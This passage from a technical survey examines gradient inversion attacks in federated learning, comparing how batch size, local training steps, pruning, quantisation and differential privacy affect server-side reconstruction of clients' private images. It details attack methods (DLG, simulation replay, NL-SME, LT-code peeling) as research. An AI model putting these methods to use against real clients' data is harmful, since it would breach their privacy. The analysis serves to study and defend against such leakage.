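| CIFAR-10 | 15.77 dB | 25.91 dB | 10.14 dB |
| CelebA faces, 128 by 128 | 11.71 dB | 19.54 dB | 7.83 dB |
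| Stanford Cars, 64 by 64 | 9.04 dB | 20.78 dB | 11.74 dB |

The gain on CIFAR-10 was about as large at rank 16, so sending fewer LoRA gradients offered little protection once the positions leaked. Attacks that directly adjust pixels benefited much less. One improved from 15.03 to 16.62 dB, and another fell from 12.75 to 12.03 dB. The generator and the extra gradients evidently work best together. A simplified version of Yin and colleagues' averaging, without the alignment step, made no statistically significant difference.

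Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it discloses the architecture and the model stays as accurate as before. Under Geiping and colleagues' stricter definition, a server that chooses an architecture to help its attack would not count as honest-but-curious. Badiya and colleagues' results show what such a design would leak, but don't show that ordinary LoRA models leak as much. On unmodified LoRA transformers, Guo and colleagues had some success with small images but failed on full-size ImageNet photographs.

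### Where plain DLG is still more exact

On the untrained, smooth LeNet, the squared distance with L-BFGS averaged 46.25 dB, while Geiping and colleagues' attack averaged 18.00 dB, a typical error of about 32 levels out of 255. But their attack's results varied far less from image to image, with a standard deviation of 3.33 dB against 12.66 dB.

Geiping and colleagues don't test which of their changes causes the loss. Total variation shifts the objective's minimum away from the private image, and cosine distance ignores the gradient's length. Adam with signed gradients takes steps of roughly constant size until its schedule shortens them, while L-BFGS can converge very quickly to a smooth minimum.

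Changing the distance does not have to reduce accuracy. *SAPAG* kept L-BFGS on a LeNet with uniform weights, and its kernel attack reached an MSE of 0.000000015 on MNIST, about a ninth of DLG's. That attack has no smoothness penalty, so total variation and Adam are the likelier causes of the lower accuracy in Geiping and colleagues' test. L-BFGS without an image penalty is therefore still the better way to measure how much a gradient reveals when the network is small, smooth and untrained.

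## Batches, image size and several local training steps

So far the attacker has mostly had the gradient of one image. Clients normally average gradients over a batch, and in federated averaging they take many training steps before sending anything.

### One gradient for several images

The gradient of a batch has the same number of values as the gradient of one image, but it depends on every pixel of every image in the batch. Eight CIFAR images have 24,576 unknown pixel values, compared with 3,072 for one image. The first layer of a small ResNet, with 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels, yields 432 gradient values whether the client averages over one image or a hundred.

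The one-layer example with a bias shows what goes wrong. Suppose the client adds a second example, $(0.1,\,0.3)$ with target 0, to the private example $(0.5,\,0.2)$. The errors are 0.9 and 0.7, and the client sends the averages:

$$\frac{0.9\,(0.5,\,0.2)+0.7\,(0.1,\,0.3)}{2}=(0.26,\,0.195),\qquad\frac{0.9+0.7}{2}=0.8$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers a single input, but for this batch of two it gives about $(0.325,\,0.244)$, a blend of both inputs. Two copies of this blend, each with a target of 0.0125, produce the same three gradient values as the private batch, so the gradient distance is zero even though the attacker has recovered neither input.

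A wider layer helps the attacker because each neuron blends the images in different proportions. But *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey and experimental test of gradient inversion, states a theorem that limits recovery. If a batch has more pixel values than the network has weights, some other batch produces the same gradient. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the theorem rules out exact recovery only for batches of more than about 3,600 CIFAR images. Du and colleagues expect attacks to fail at much smaller batch sizes, as Zhu and Blaschko's layer-by-layer counts would also suggest.

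### Updating one dummy image at a time

When Zhu and colleagues ran DLG on a whole batch, it converged too slowly. Their fix was to take the dummy images in turn. With $N$ images, step $i$ changes only one of them, together with its label:

$$x'^{(i\bmod N)}\leftarrow x'^{(i\bmod N)}-\eta\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial x'^{(i\bmod N)}}$$

The attacker still computes the dummy gradient from all $N$ images. The table shows the number of iterations needed for CIFAR images on a ResNet-20, and the last column shows that number divided by the batch size.

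| Batch size | Iterations | Updates per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 270 |
| 2 | 602 | 301 |
| 4 | 1,173 | 293 |
| 8 | 2,711 | 339 |

An image in a batch of eight needed only about a quarter more updates than an image alone. The total work grew much faster, because there were ten times as many iterations and each one processed eight images. Zhu and colleagues report a single number for each batch size and no failure rate. They give no figures for updating all the images together, so it is unknown how much updating one image at a time helped.

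"Deep Leakage from Gradients" reports that DLG works only for batches of up to 8 and images of up to 64 by 64 pixels, and suggests using larger batches and enlarging images as defences. The eight recovered images it shows have more stray pixels than images recovered singly, and are not always in the original order.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the slow convergence to the order of the images. A batch of $N$ images has $N!$ orderings, or 40,320 for eight images, and they think this makes it hard for the optimiser to choose a direction. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked whether all the orderings wouldn't give the same loss. They do, because the batch gradient is an average and doesn't depend on order. Every ordering of the private batch therefore has a gradient distance of zero, and the attacker could use any of them. Having 40,320 correct solutions instead of one doesn't by itself make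 the search harder.

The orderings could still cause a problem when two dummy images are similar. If the images and their labels are identical, $D$ has the same slope for both, so a plain gradient step that updates them together leaves them identical. Random starting noise prevents an exact tie, but similar dummies would still separate slowly. Updating one at a time breaks such ties, which may be why it helped.

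If the attacker already knows the labels and no two images share one, each dummy image belongs to one label and only one ordering is possible. Guo and colleagues ran Geiping and colleagues' attack under these conditions on CIFAR-100, and the reconstructions still got worse as the batch grew. The number of possible orderings therefore can't be the only reason large batches are hard, at least for that attack.

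When images in a batch share a label, they can again be swapped without changing the gradient. In batches of four CIFAR-10 images, Guo and colleagues measured a PSNR of 22.0 dB when all the labels differed and 14.0 dB when all four were the same. Gradients are also similar within a class, and the test can't separate that effect from the effect of the interchangeable orderings.

### How far batch size and resolution can grow

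Geiping and colleagues attacked the average gradient of 100 CIFAR-100 images on a ResNet, far more than DLG's limit of eight. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a viewer could still identify the object in the five best. The team had expected the averaging to distort all the images about equally.

If damage is uneven, an average score can hide a serious leak. Du and colleagues argue that images in a batch usually come back with similar quality, so the average is good enough. Their own measurements don't support this. They counted a CIFAR-10 image as leaked if its copy had a PSNR above 18 dB and an LPIPS below 0.1, and also estimated how often an attack recovered the most vulnerable image in the batch. These are the results for an attack that adjusts pixels directly:

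| Batch size | Share of images leaked | Chance of recovering the most vulnerable image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% |
| 15 | 15% | 84% |
| 20 | 4% | 48% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

At a batch size of 15, the attacker failed to recover most images but usually recovered at least one. An attack using an image generator recovered only 0.1% of the images in batches of 100, but it recovered the most vulnerable image almost 9% of the time.

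Two differences may explain the apparent conflict between the zeros at batch sizes 50 and 100 and the five recognisable images of Geiping and colleagues. Geiping and colleagues judged by eye, and they used CIFAR-100, where labels repeat less often than in CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels for a batch of 50 images.

In a wider comparison of four attacks on ResNet-18, Du and colleagues found that attacks worked well for images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and batches smaller than 30. Zhu and colleagues had given about the same resolution limit for DLG five years earlier. The limit isn't sharp, since Geiping and colleagues had recovered some recognisable full-size ImageNet photographs one at a time. Du and colleagues also took their small images from CIFAR-10 and those of 128 by 128 pixels and above from ImageNet, so the subject matter changed along with the size.

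Larger images contain more fine detail that a reconstruction can lose. Du and colleagues' reconstructions of clocks preserved the outline but not the time shown, and numbers and text in reconstructions of other photographs were illegible. For a scanned letter or a medical form, that loss of legibility would matter more than overall similarity to the original.

Guo and colleagues also use their convergence bound, the one in which the effect of the starting image fades, to explain why size matters. The part of the total error that remains after many iterations is:

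$$\frac{\sqrt{2BCHW(\mu+L)}}{\mu}\,\kappa$$

$B$ is the batch size, and $C$, $H$ and $W$ are the number of colour channels, the height and the width of the images. The constants $\mu$ and $L$ describe the curvature of the attack's objective, and $\kappa$ limits how much its slope varies between training rounds. The theorem is presented as showing that recovery quality falls with the square root of batch size and resolution. But the total error over $BCHW$ pixel values grows with the square root of their number even if the typical error per pixel stays the same. Dividing by $\sqrt{BCHW}$ to get that typical error removes batch size and resolution from the expression, so the theorem doesn't explain why larger batches and images were harder to recover in the experiments.

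### What several local steps hide

The reviewer who called DLG's setting contrived expected averaging over many local steps to largely prevent reconstruction, but whether it does depends on the data the client trains on.

Suppose the client in the one-layer example has only the private example $(0.5,\,0.2)$ and takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The error is 0.9 at the first step and about 0.784 at the second. Each gradient is the error times $(0.5,\,0.2)$ for the weights and the error for the bias, so the sums over both steps are about $(0.842,\,0.337)$ and 1.684. Dividing the weight sums by the bias sum still gives $(0.5,\,0.2)$. If the server halves the sums and treats them as one gradient, DLG can match them exactly too, but it would return the right input with a target of about 0.058 instead of 0.

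The division works for any network that starts with a fully connected layer with biases, as long as the client trains on a single image and the bias changes don't cancel out. Every step then adds a multiple of that image to each row of the first layer's weights.

With several images or a convolutional first layer, the weights between local steps, which the attacker can't see, matter because the private batch's gradient at the starting weights generally doesn't match the update. DLG measures the gradient distance at only one set of weights, so the private images are no longer guaranteed to minimize it.

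Geiping and colleagues deal with this by replaying the client's training on the dummy images:

1. The attacker starts from the weights the server sent out.
2. The attacker computes a gradient on the dummy images and takes a step with the client's learning rate.
3. The attacker repeats this for as many steps as the client took.
4. The attacker compares the total change in the weights with the client's, using the cosine distance, and adjusts the dummy images to reduce the difference.

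The last step requires differentiating through the whole simulated run, so the amount of computation grows with every local step. The attacker also has to know the client's settings. Geiping and colleagues assume the server knows the number of local steps, but say that if the number is small, the server could find it by trying each possibility.

They ran 100 experiments per setting on CIFAR-10 images:

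| Images | Batch size | Passes over the data | Local steps | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25.05 ± 3.28 dB |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 16.92 ± 2.10 dB |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 16.49 ± 1.02 dB |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 16.58 ± 0.96 dB |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 14.66 ± 1.12 dB |

In these tests, the number of images affected reconstruction quality much more than the number of local training steps. Five steps on the same eight images were no harder to invert than one. Splitting the eight images into batches of two lowered the quality by almost 2 dB, and going from one image to eight lowered it by more than 8 dB.

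In a separate test with one image, quality did not drop even after 100 steps. The learning rate was only 0.0001, so the weights probably barely moved and the 100 gradients would have been nearly identical. The attack failed at a learning rate of 0.1, but Geiping and colleagues say training would diverge at that rate.

These results only partly address the reviewer's point. The network was untrained, the attacker knew the labels, and no two images in a batch had the same label. At 16.5 dB, a typical pixel is off by about 38 levels out of 255.

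### Tests closer to real deployments

Du and colleagues conclude, contrary to Geiping and colleagues, that taking several local steps weakens the attack. They attacked a ResNet-18 after clients had taken several steps on one small batch. With four CIFAR-10 images, the LPIPS of the pixel attack rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. They treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. On batches of eight CIFAR-100 images, both the pixel attack and the generator attack exceeded 0.1 by the fourth step.

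They also derive a formula for a fully connected network with a single private input, in which the error grows with the number of steps. It assumes the attacker treats the whole update as one gradient and works backwards from the network's output, so it applies only to that method. An attacker who instead divides the first layer's weight changes by its bias changes, as in the one-layer example, recovers the input exactly.

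In another test, the clients made one pass over their data in mini-batches of four CIFAR-10 images. LPIPS rose from 0.017 with one mini-batch to 0.143 with ten, even when the attacker knew the batch size and could imitate the client's steps. But ten mini-batches also meant 40 images instead of four. In the batch-size test above, a single batch of 20 images scored 0.093 and one of 50 scored 0.117, so more than half of the rise probably came from the extra images rather than the extra steps.

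Du and colleagues point out that real clients often hold thousands of images and would take far more than ten steps. They also trained nine networks with federated averaging for 100 rounds and attacked each one during training, but the attacks worked only in the early rounds. On VGG-11, a plain convolutional network, the PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. Du and colleagues conclude that attacks on practical systems are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible".

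Guo and colleagues tested how much an attacking server gains by knowing the client's settings. With full simulation, the server knows the learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and replays the training with them. With rough simulation, it replays the training with the wrong settings. Without simulation, it treats the update as a single gradient. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for CIFAR-100 images.

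| Passes | Batch size | Full simulation | Rough simulation | No simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.02 | 12.26 | 11.40 |
| 1 | 8 | 14.11 | 11.75 | 11.53 |
| 1 | 16 | 14.50 | 12.26 | 11.57 |
| 5 | 1 | 11.51 | 10.93 | 11.48 |
| 5 | 8 | 14.58 | 11.63 | 10.48 |
| 5 | 16 | 14.85 | 12.22 | 11.03 |

For one pass, the rough simulation has the same PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS at batch sizes of 1 and 16, so one of the rows may be a copying error. In the rest of the table, knowing the settings fairly consistently raised PSNR by 3 to 4 dB with batches of 16 and made almost no difference with batches of one, where the client takes the most steps.

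Du and colleagues found that knowing the batch size made hardly any difference. They consider such knowledge unrealistic because clients don't have to disclose their settings, but a server operator who supplies the clients' training software would know them.

Guo and colleagues conclude that federated averaging resists these attacks by itself. But their PSNR scores with full simulation, up to about 15 dB, are close to the 14.7 to 16.9 dB that Geiping and colleagues got from several images and described as a privacy leak. The two groups disagree more about whether such poor copies are a privacy breach than about how good the copies are. PSNR can't settle this because it is a poor predictor of whether people can recognize an image.

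Du and colleagues' LPIPS cut-off of 0.1 can't be carried over to other work, because papers evidently compute the score differently. CIFAR-100 reconstructions with a PSNR of about 14.9 dB have an average LPIPS of 0.11 in Guo and colleagues' tests but 0.48 in the experiments on longer local training described next.

### Matching an update without replaying it

Replaying hundreds of local steps for every adjustment to the dummy images takes a lot of computation. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, avoid this by searching for a substitute for the weights the client's model passed through.

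If the learning rate $\eta$ is constant, the weights $W_0$ that the server sent and the weights $W_T$ that came back after $T$ steps give the average of the hidden gradients:

$$\frac{W_0-W_T}{\eta\,T}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}g_\tau$$

An earlier method, SME, jointly adjusts the images and a point on the straight line between $W_0$ and $W_T$ to make the images' gradient at that point match this average. But the client's real path bends, so the best point may lie off the line. The average of several gradients also generally differs from the gradient at the average weights. For example, if a gradient entry were $w^2$ and the client passed through $w=0$ and $w=2$, the average would be 2, but the value at the midpoint would be 1.

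NL-SME therefore lets the point leave the line by a displacement $q$, with a penalty on large displacements, and averages the gradients at two points on either side of it:

$$\hat{W}=(1-t)W_0+tW_T+q,\qquad G=\tfrac12\big[g(\hat{W}+hv)+g(\hat{W}-hv)\big],\qquad v=W_T-W_0$$

The attack adjusts $t$, $q$, $h$ and the dummy images together so that $G$ points in the same direction as the client's update. It also penalises total variation and predictions that disagree with the known labels. Each iteration needs two gradients, no matter how many steps the client took.

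Xia and colleagues tested it on clients with 50 images and batches of 10. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

| Dataset | Local steps | Cosine attack at the starting weights | SME | NL-SME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 100 | 16.4 | 21.4 | 24.2 |
| FEMNIST | 250 | 13.3 | 20.4 | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 14.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 12.0 | 18.2 | 23.9 |

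NL-SME needs twice as much computation per iteration as SME, but it still scored 4.65 dB higher on CIFAR-100 when both computed the same number of gradients. The main comparison doesn't include a full replay of the client's training, so it doesn't show how much reconstruction quality is lost by using the shortcut.

Xia and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the claim that local steps alone protect images. After 250 steps, their CIFAR-100 copies were about 9 dB better than those Guo and colleagues got with full simulation, though the networks and clients differed. The victim networks were small and untrained, the attacker knew all the labels, and clients used a constant learning rate without momentum. Xia and colleagues also assume that the server knows the training settings, but their published algorithm uses only the direction of the update, so it doesn't need the learning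 rate.

They also mixed the target's update with the average of four other clients' updates, giving the target three-quarters of the weight, and still reached 25.1 dB. The target would have only one-fifth of the weight in an ordinary average of five equal clients.

### Exact recovery of whole batches

All these attacks search for images and return approximations, but for some networks an honest-but-curious server can calculate most of a large batch exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* reports that a passive attacker recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, along with their labels, from one round of federated SGD.

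The network must begin with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, so that only the images that activate a neuron contribute to its gradient. If exactly one image activates the neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that image.

Suppose a batch contains two images, $A=(0.5,\,0.2)$ and $B=(0.1,\,0.7)$. Only $A$ activates the first neuron, which has a weight gradient of $(0.2,\,0.08)$ and a bias gradient of 0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $A$. Both images activate the second neuron, which has a weight gradient of $(0.16,\,0.13)$ and a bias gradient of 0.4, so the same division gives a blend of the two images, $(0.4,\,0.325)$. The server runs $A$ through its own copy of the network and finds that $A$ contributed $(0.15,\,0.06)$ to the second neuron's weight gradient and 0.3 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these contributions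 leaves $(0.01,\,0.07)$ and 0.1, and their ratio is $B$.

Each recovered image can expose others in this way. The procedure comes from Luby Transform codes, which rebuild a message from overlapping combinations of its parts.

The server checks each candidate image before subtracting it, because a wrong subtraction would corrupt every later step. It does this while trying every class to identify the image's label. A real image with its true label exactly reproduces the bias gradients of the neurons it came from, while a blend of images doesn't with any label.

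The cascade needs some neurons that only one image activates. If each of 100 images had an independent 50% chance of activating a neuron, the chance of exactly one doing so would be about $10^{-28}$. In practice, some neurons respond weakly to the average image and fire only for unusual ones. The attack therefore recovers unusual images first, such as very dark photographs, and recovers typical ones late or never.

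The experiments used an untrained two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU neurons in its first layer. Any layers can follow the first one, but the result doesn't apply to an ordinary ResNet, which starts with a convolution. The attack also doesn't handle federated averaging. The calculations used 64-bit numbers, and at the lower precision of ordinary training, rounding errors might build up from one subtraction to the next.

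A server that is allowed to change the first layer's biases, which an honest-but-curious server is not, can control how many images activate each neuron. One attack of this kind recovered 98% of a batch of 300 images without any outside data.

The passive result shows that nearly all of 128 images can be recoverable from their averaged gradients. If DLG failed on the same gradients, the cause would be its search, not a lack of information. But the peeling attack does not search, so its success does not show that L-BFGS would find those images. The evidence for DLG's own search on batches still covers only up to eight small images and one training step.

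### Knowing that a reconstruction is right

An attacker without the originals also has to judge which reconstructions are accurate. A person can discard reconstructed photographs that look like noise, but in a table of incomes and ages, a blend of two people looks as plausible as a real record. A small gradient distance doesn't show that a reconstruction is correct either, since the distance was zero for the blended pair in the one-layer example.

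According to *No More Guessing*, one earlier method for tabular data repeated the same search 10 to 30 times and treated the quarter of the values that varied least between runs as reliable. Repeating the search is slow, and different runs can produce the same wrong answer.

*No More Guessing* replaces that guesswork with a test, but requires a malicious server. The server gives several first-layer neurons the same weights but different biases. Each neuron is then active for all records above its threshold, and the difference between two neighbouring neurons' gradients comes from the records between their thresholds. An earlier attack kept halving the intervals between thresholds until they were narrower than a preset width, then assumed that each interval held a single record. As a result, it blended two records that were closer together than that width.

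The new attack checks algebraically whether a slice contains exactly one record. If it does, the server recovers the record and its target value and stops dividing that slice. Otherwise, it keeps dividing. In a small two-dimensional example with three records, the new attack took 4 rounds instead of 6. In another example, where two records lay very close together, the earlier attack stopped too soon and returned a wrong answer, while the new one separated them in 8 rounds. In every round, the client has to compute a gradient on the same full batch, using weights that the server has newly altered.

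## What happens when the shared gradient is altered

A client can alter its gradient before sharing it by adding noise, rounding the numbers, or pruning, which sets some entries to zero. Many systems already round and prune gradients to save bandwidth. After any of these changes, DLG tries to match the altered gradient instead of the original.

### How a changed target misleads the search

If the client sends $\tilde g$ in place of the true gradient $g$, the gradient distance at the private image rises from zero to $\lVert g-\tilde g\rVert^2$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $m$ entries, this is about $m\sigma^2$. Another image may now match $\tilde g$ more closely, in which case the private image no longer minimizes DLG's objective.

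In the one-layer example with a bias, the private input is $(0.5,\,0.2)$ with target 0, and the true gradient is $(0.45,\,0.18)$ for the weights and 0.9 for the bias. The table shows three ways to alter this gradient.

| Change | Gradient sent | Distance at the private example | Example with distance zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding noise | (0.50, 0.15), 0.80 | 0.0134 | (0.625, 0.1875), target 0.2 |
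| Rounding to the nearest 0.25 | (0.50, 0.25), 1.00 | 0.0174 | (0.5, 0.25), target 0 |
| Pruning the smallest entry | (0.45, 0), 0.90 | 0.0324 | (0.5, 0), target −0.4 |

This model has as many unknowns as gradient entries, so some wrong example always fits the altered gradient exactly. A deep network usually has far more gradient entries than the image has pixels, so probably no image fits an altered gradient exactly, and DLG can at best find the image whose gradient is closest.

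The damage to the recovered image depends on the network as well as the noise. As the inversion influence function predicts, the same noise barely affects recovery of an image that the network gets badly wrong, but prevents recovery of an image that the network already fits well.

### The tests in the DLG paper

Zhu and colleagues measured the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with altered gradients, and judged by eye whether DLG still recovered a recognisable image.

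| Change to the gradient | Accuracy | Did DLG recover the image? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise, 0.0001 | 75.6% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise, 0.001 | 73.3% | Yes, with stray pixels |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 45.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 1% or less | No |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.1% | Yes |
| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | No |

Laplacian noise stopped the attack at the same levels as Gaussian noise, with accuracies within one percentage point. No noise level in the table both stopped the attack and left a useful classifier.

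It is unclear how much noise these levels represent, so an engineer copying the setting would have to guess. The paper calls the level a "scale" in its introduction and a variance in its section on defences. If 0.01 is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.1, ten times what it would be if 0.01 were the standard deviation.

The two 16-bit formats that Zhu and colleagues tried change each entry by at most about 0.05% and 0.4% of its value, which is too little to disrupt the search. Eight-bit integers have only 256 levels, usually spaced evenly over a range that covers the largest entry, so anything smaller than about 1/250 of that entry becomes zero. If a few entries are much larger than the rest, most of the gradient is rounded to zero. That would explain why 8-bit rounding hurt both the attack and the training, though the paper doesn't describe its rounding scheme.

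Zhu and colleagues also pruned between 1% and 70% of the gradient's entries, starting with the smallest. Pruning up to 10% had almost no effect on the attack. At 20% the recovered images had obvious flaws, and beyond that they were unrecognisable. The paper doesn't report accuracy for training with pruned gradients. It relies on earlier work in which networks trained with more than 99% of gradient entries removed lost no accuracy. This was possible because the client saved the entries it dropped and added them to later gradients, a technique called error compensation. On this basis, Zhu and colleagues recommend pruning as the most effective defence that leaves the training setup unchanged.

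The 20% threshold is surprisingly low. If the gradient's entries followed a bell curve centered on zero, setting the smallest fifth to zero would remove only about 0.4% of its squared length. So small a change probably disrupts a sensitive search rather than erasing the image from the gradient, and a more robust attack might still work.

### Attacks that allow for the defence

DLG treats a pruned entry as a real zero, but an attacker who knows about the pruning can treat it as missing. Suppose the attacker in the one-layer example receives the weight gradient $(0.45,\,0)$ and the bias gradient 0.9, and knows that the target is 0. The bias gradient equals the error, so dividing 0.45 by 0.9 gives the first input, 0.5. Because the target is 0, the output is also 0.9, so $0.5+2x_2=0.9$ and the second input is 0.2. The attacker recovers the private input exactly, even though pruning removed the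 only entry that measured $x_2$ directly.

Balunović and colleagues tested the same idea on images. Their clients set a random half of the gradient entries to zero, then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$. An entry $\tilde g_k$ of the altered gradient is then either pure noise or the true value plus noise, with equal probability. If $g'_k$ is the dummy gradient, the attacker should maximise:

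$$\sum_k\log\Big[\tfrac12 e^{-\tilde g_k^2/2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12 e^{-(\tilde g_k-g'_k)^2/2\sigma^2}\Big]+\log p(x')$$

The first term in the bracket limits the penalty for an entry near zero, whatever the dummy gradient has there, because the client may have removed it. These are the PSNR scores on CIFAR-10 with an untrained network:

| Change to the gradient | Adapted attack | Squared distance | Cosine distance |
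|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.86 dB | 21.81 dB | 21.53 dB |
| Half the entries removed, then Gaussian noise | 20.73 dB | 16.60 dB | 18.73 dB |

Removing half the entries lowered reconstruction quality by more than 5 dB for the attack with the squared distance, but by only about 1 dB for the adapted attack. After 500 training steps, the adapted attack was still 3 dB better. The noise test's standard deviation of 0.1 is a variance of 0.01, which is the level that stopped DLG if the paper's figures are variances. The comparison is loose because gradients from different networks differ in size. At 21.8 dB, a typical pixel is still off by about 21 levels out of 255.

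Balunović and colleagues then attacked three published defences from 2021, one image at a time on CIFAR-10. Each had resisted earlier attacks.

- **Soteria** alters the gradient of a single layer, choosing changes that should distort a reconstruction as much as possible. The attacker leaves that layer out of the gradient distance and matches the rest. An attacker who doesn't know which layer it is can try each in turn. This worked even when the defended layer held about 80% of the network's weights.
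- **ATS** trains on heavily transformed images, using combinations of transformations that make a trained network's gradients hard to invert. Geiping and colleagues' ordinary attack recovered large parts of the images early in training, because an untrained network leaks whatever the transformation.
- **PRECODE** inserts a layer with random outputs near the end of the network. In a fully connected network, the attacker divides the first layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient. The randomness changes both by the same factor, so it cancels. The copies were perfect, with PSNRs above 150 dB.

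Images recovered after ten training steps were very close to the originals. Leakage fell as training went on, so a test on a fully trained network would have missed the worst leakage. Balunović and colleagues therefore want researchers to test defences throughout training.

### Heavily compressed gradients

In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) examined whether pruning protects images at the compression levels Zhu and colleagues had in mind. They assumed an honest-but-curious server and clients that take several local steps. They considered top-$k$ pruning, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries, and quantisation, which rounds each entry to one of a few levels.

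One common quantiser rounds gradient entries at random. If the levels are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, an entry of 0.18 becomes 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The average result is still 0.18, so the errors tend to cancel over many training steps. They can also partly cancel for an attacker, because thousands of gradient entries may depend on the same pixel.

The attack first reads the label from the gradient. It then searches over a compact version of the image, such as a shrunken copy, which it enlarges before computing each dummy gradient. Halving the height and width of a 224 by 224 photograph cuts the unknowns from 150,528 to 37,632, leaving fewer values to recover from a damaged gradient. Adam minimises the ordinary squared distance between gradients, and the attacker can clean up the result with a public image-denoising network. Yue and colleagues conclude that neither quantisation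 nor top-$k$ pruning is an effective defence, and that engineers shouldn't treat privacy as a by-product of compression. Shrinking the image can lose fine detail, but they argue that a copy can reveal what a picture shows even if its pixels don't match.

*Fast Generation-Based Gradient Leakage Attacks against Highly Compressed Gradients* describes another attack, which avoids the search. The attacker trains a generator in advance on other images to turn a convolutional layer's outputs back into pictures. The attacker then works out the layer's outputs from a compressed gradient and passes them to the generator, which rebuilds the whole batch in milliseconds.

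Ren and Zhang (2026) give the clearest numbers on pruning in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*. They pruned 90% of the gradient entries of a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations and compared DLG with CI-Net, an attack built on an over-parameterised image generator. The table gives the SSIM of the recovered images.

| Images | DLG, no defence | DLG, pruned | CI-Net, no defence | CI-Net, pruned |
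|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

On CIFAR-10, pruning stopped DLG, as the DLG paper said it would, and lowered accuracy only from 91.2% to 89.7%, but it left CI-Net's reconstructions largely intact. On the other two datasets, it badly degraded CI-Net's reconstructions too. Pruning therefore offers some protection, but a defence that stops DLG may still fail against a better attack.

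Other researchers are more positive about compression. *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning* (2024) found compressed training much more resistant to gradient inversion than uncompressed training. Du and colleagues tested four ways of processing gradients in a realistic federated setting and concluded that even simple ones, such as quantisation, stop current attacks without hurting accuracy. Both results can be consistent with those of Yue and colleagues. Compression makes inversion harder, often hard enough to stop current attacks when clients also train on many images for many steps, but it sets no limit on what future attacks might recover.

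### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy does set such a limit, because its guarantee holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented. A randomised procedure $\mathcal M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible outputs:

$$\Pr[\mathcal M(d)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(d')\in S]+\delta$$

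Swapping one example for another can therefore change the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small $\delta$.

The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, has two steps. The client first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $a$:

$$\bar g=g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{a}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

It then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $a\sigma$ to every entry. Clipping matters as much as the noise, because without a cap one unusual image could shift the total by far more than the noise can hide. The DLG tests and those of Balunović and colleagues added noise without clipping, so the noise gave no formal privacy guarantee.

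Suppose $\delta$ is zero and the attacker has narrowed the private image down to two equally likely candidates. With $\varepsilon=1$, the gradient can make the attacker at most 73% sure of the right one. With $\varepsilon=4$ the limit is 98%, which is hardly any protection. But if a million images were equally likely beforehand, $\varepsilon=4$ would still keep the attacker's confidence in any one of them below about 55 in a million. So a setting too weak to hide whether a client used a known picture can still prevent an attacker from recovering an unknown one. Yue and colleagues write that differential privacy does not imply protection against reconstruction, which is fair for very large $\varepsilon$ but too sweeping in general.

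The guarantee weakens with every round, since each new gradient reveals a little more and the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. It also covers only one example at a time, so if all of a client's photographs show the same person, hiding any single photograph doesn't hide the person. Stricter versions protect all of a client's data together, but they require more noise.

Adding noise can sharply reduce accuracy. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 clients and $\varepsilon=4$. They treated the server as the attacker, so each client had to add noise before sending anything. Accuracy fell from 70.0% with ordinary federated averaging to between 29.1% and 52.2% with three differentially private methods, which also took seven to nine times as much computation per round. The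 reconstruction quality of Geiping and colleagues' attack fell from 16.2 dB to below 10 dB.

Ren and Zhang also point out that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training while the gradients shrink, so the noise obscures the signal late in training. But gradients leak the most at the start, when they are large enough to stand out from the noise. In their CIFAR-10 test, a noise scale of 0.001 lowered accuracy by four points, and CI-Net still reached an SSIM of 0.94. Raising the scale to 0.004 lowered accuracy by another two points and cut the SSIM to 0.29.

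### What secure aggregation hides

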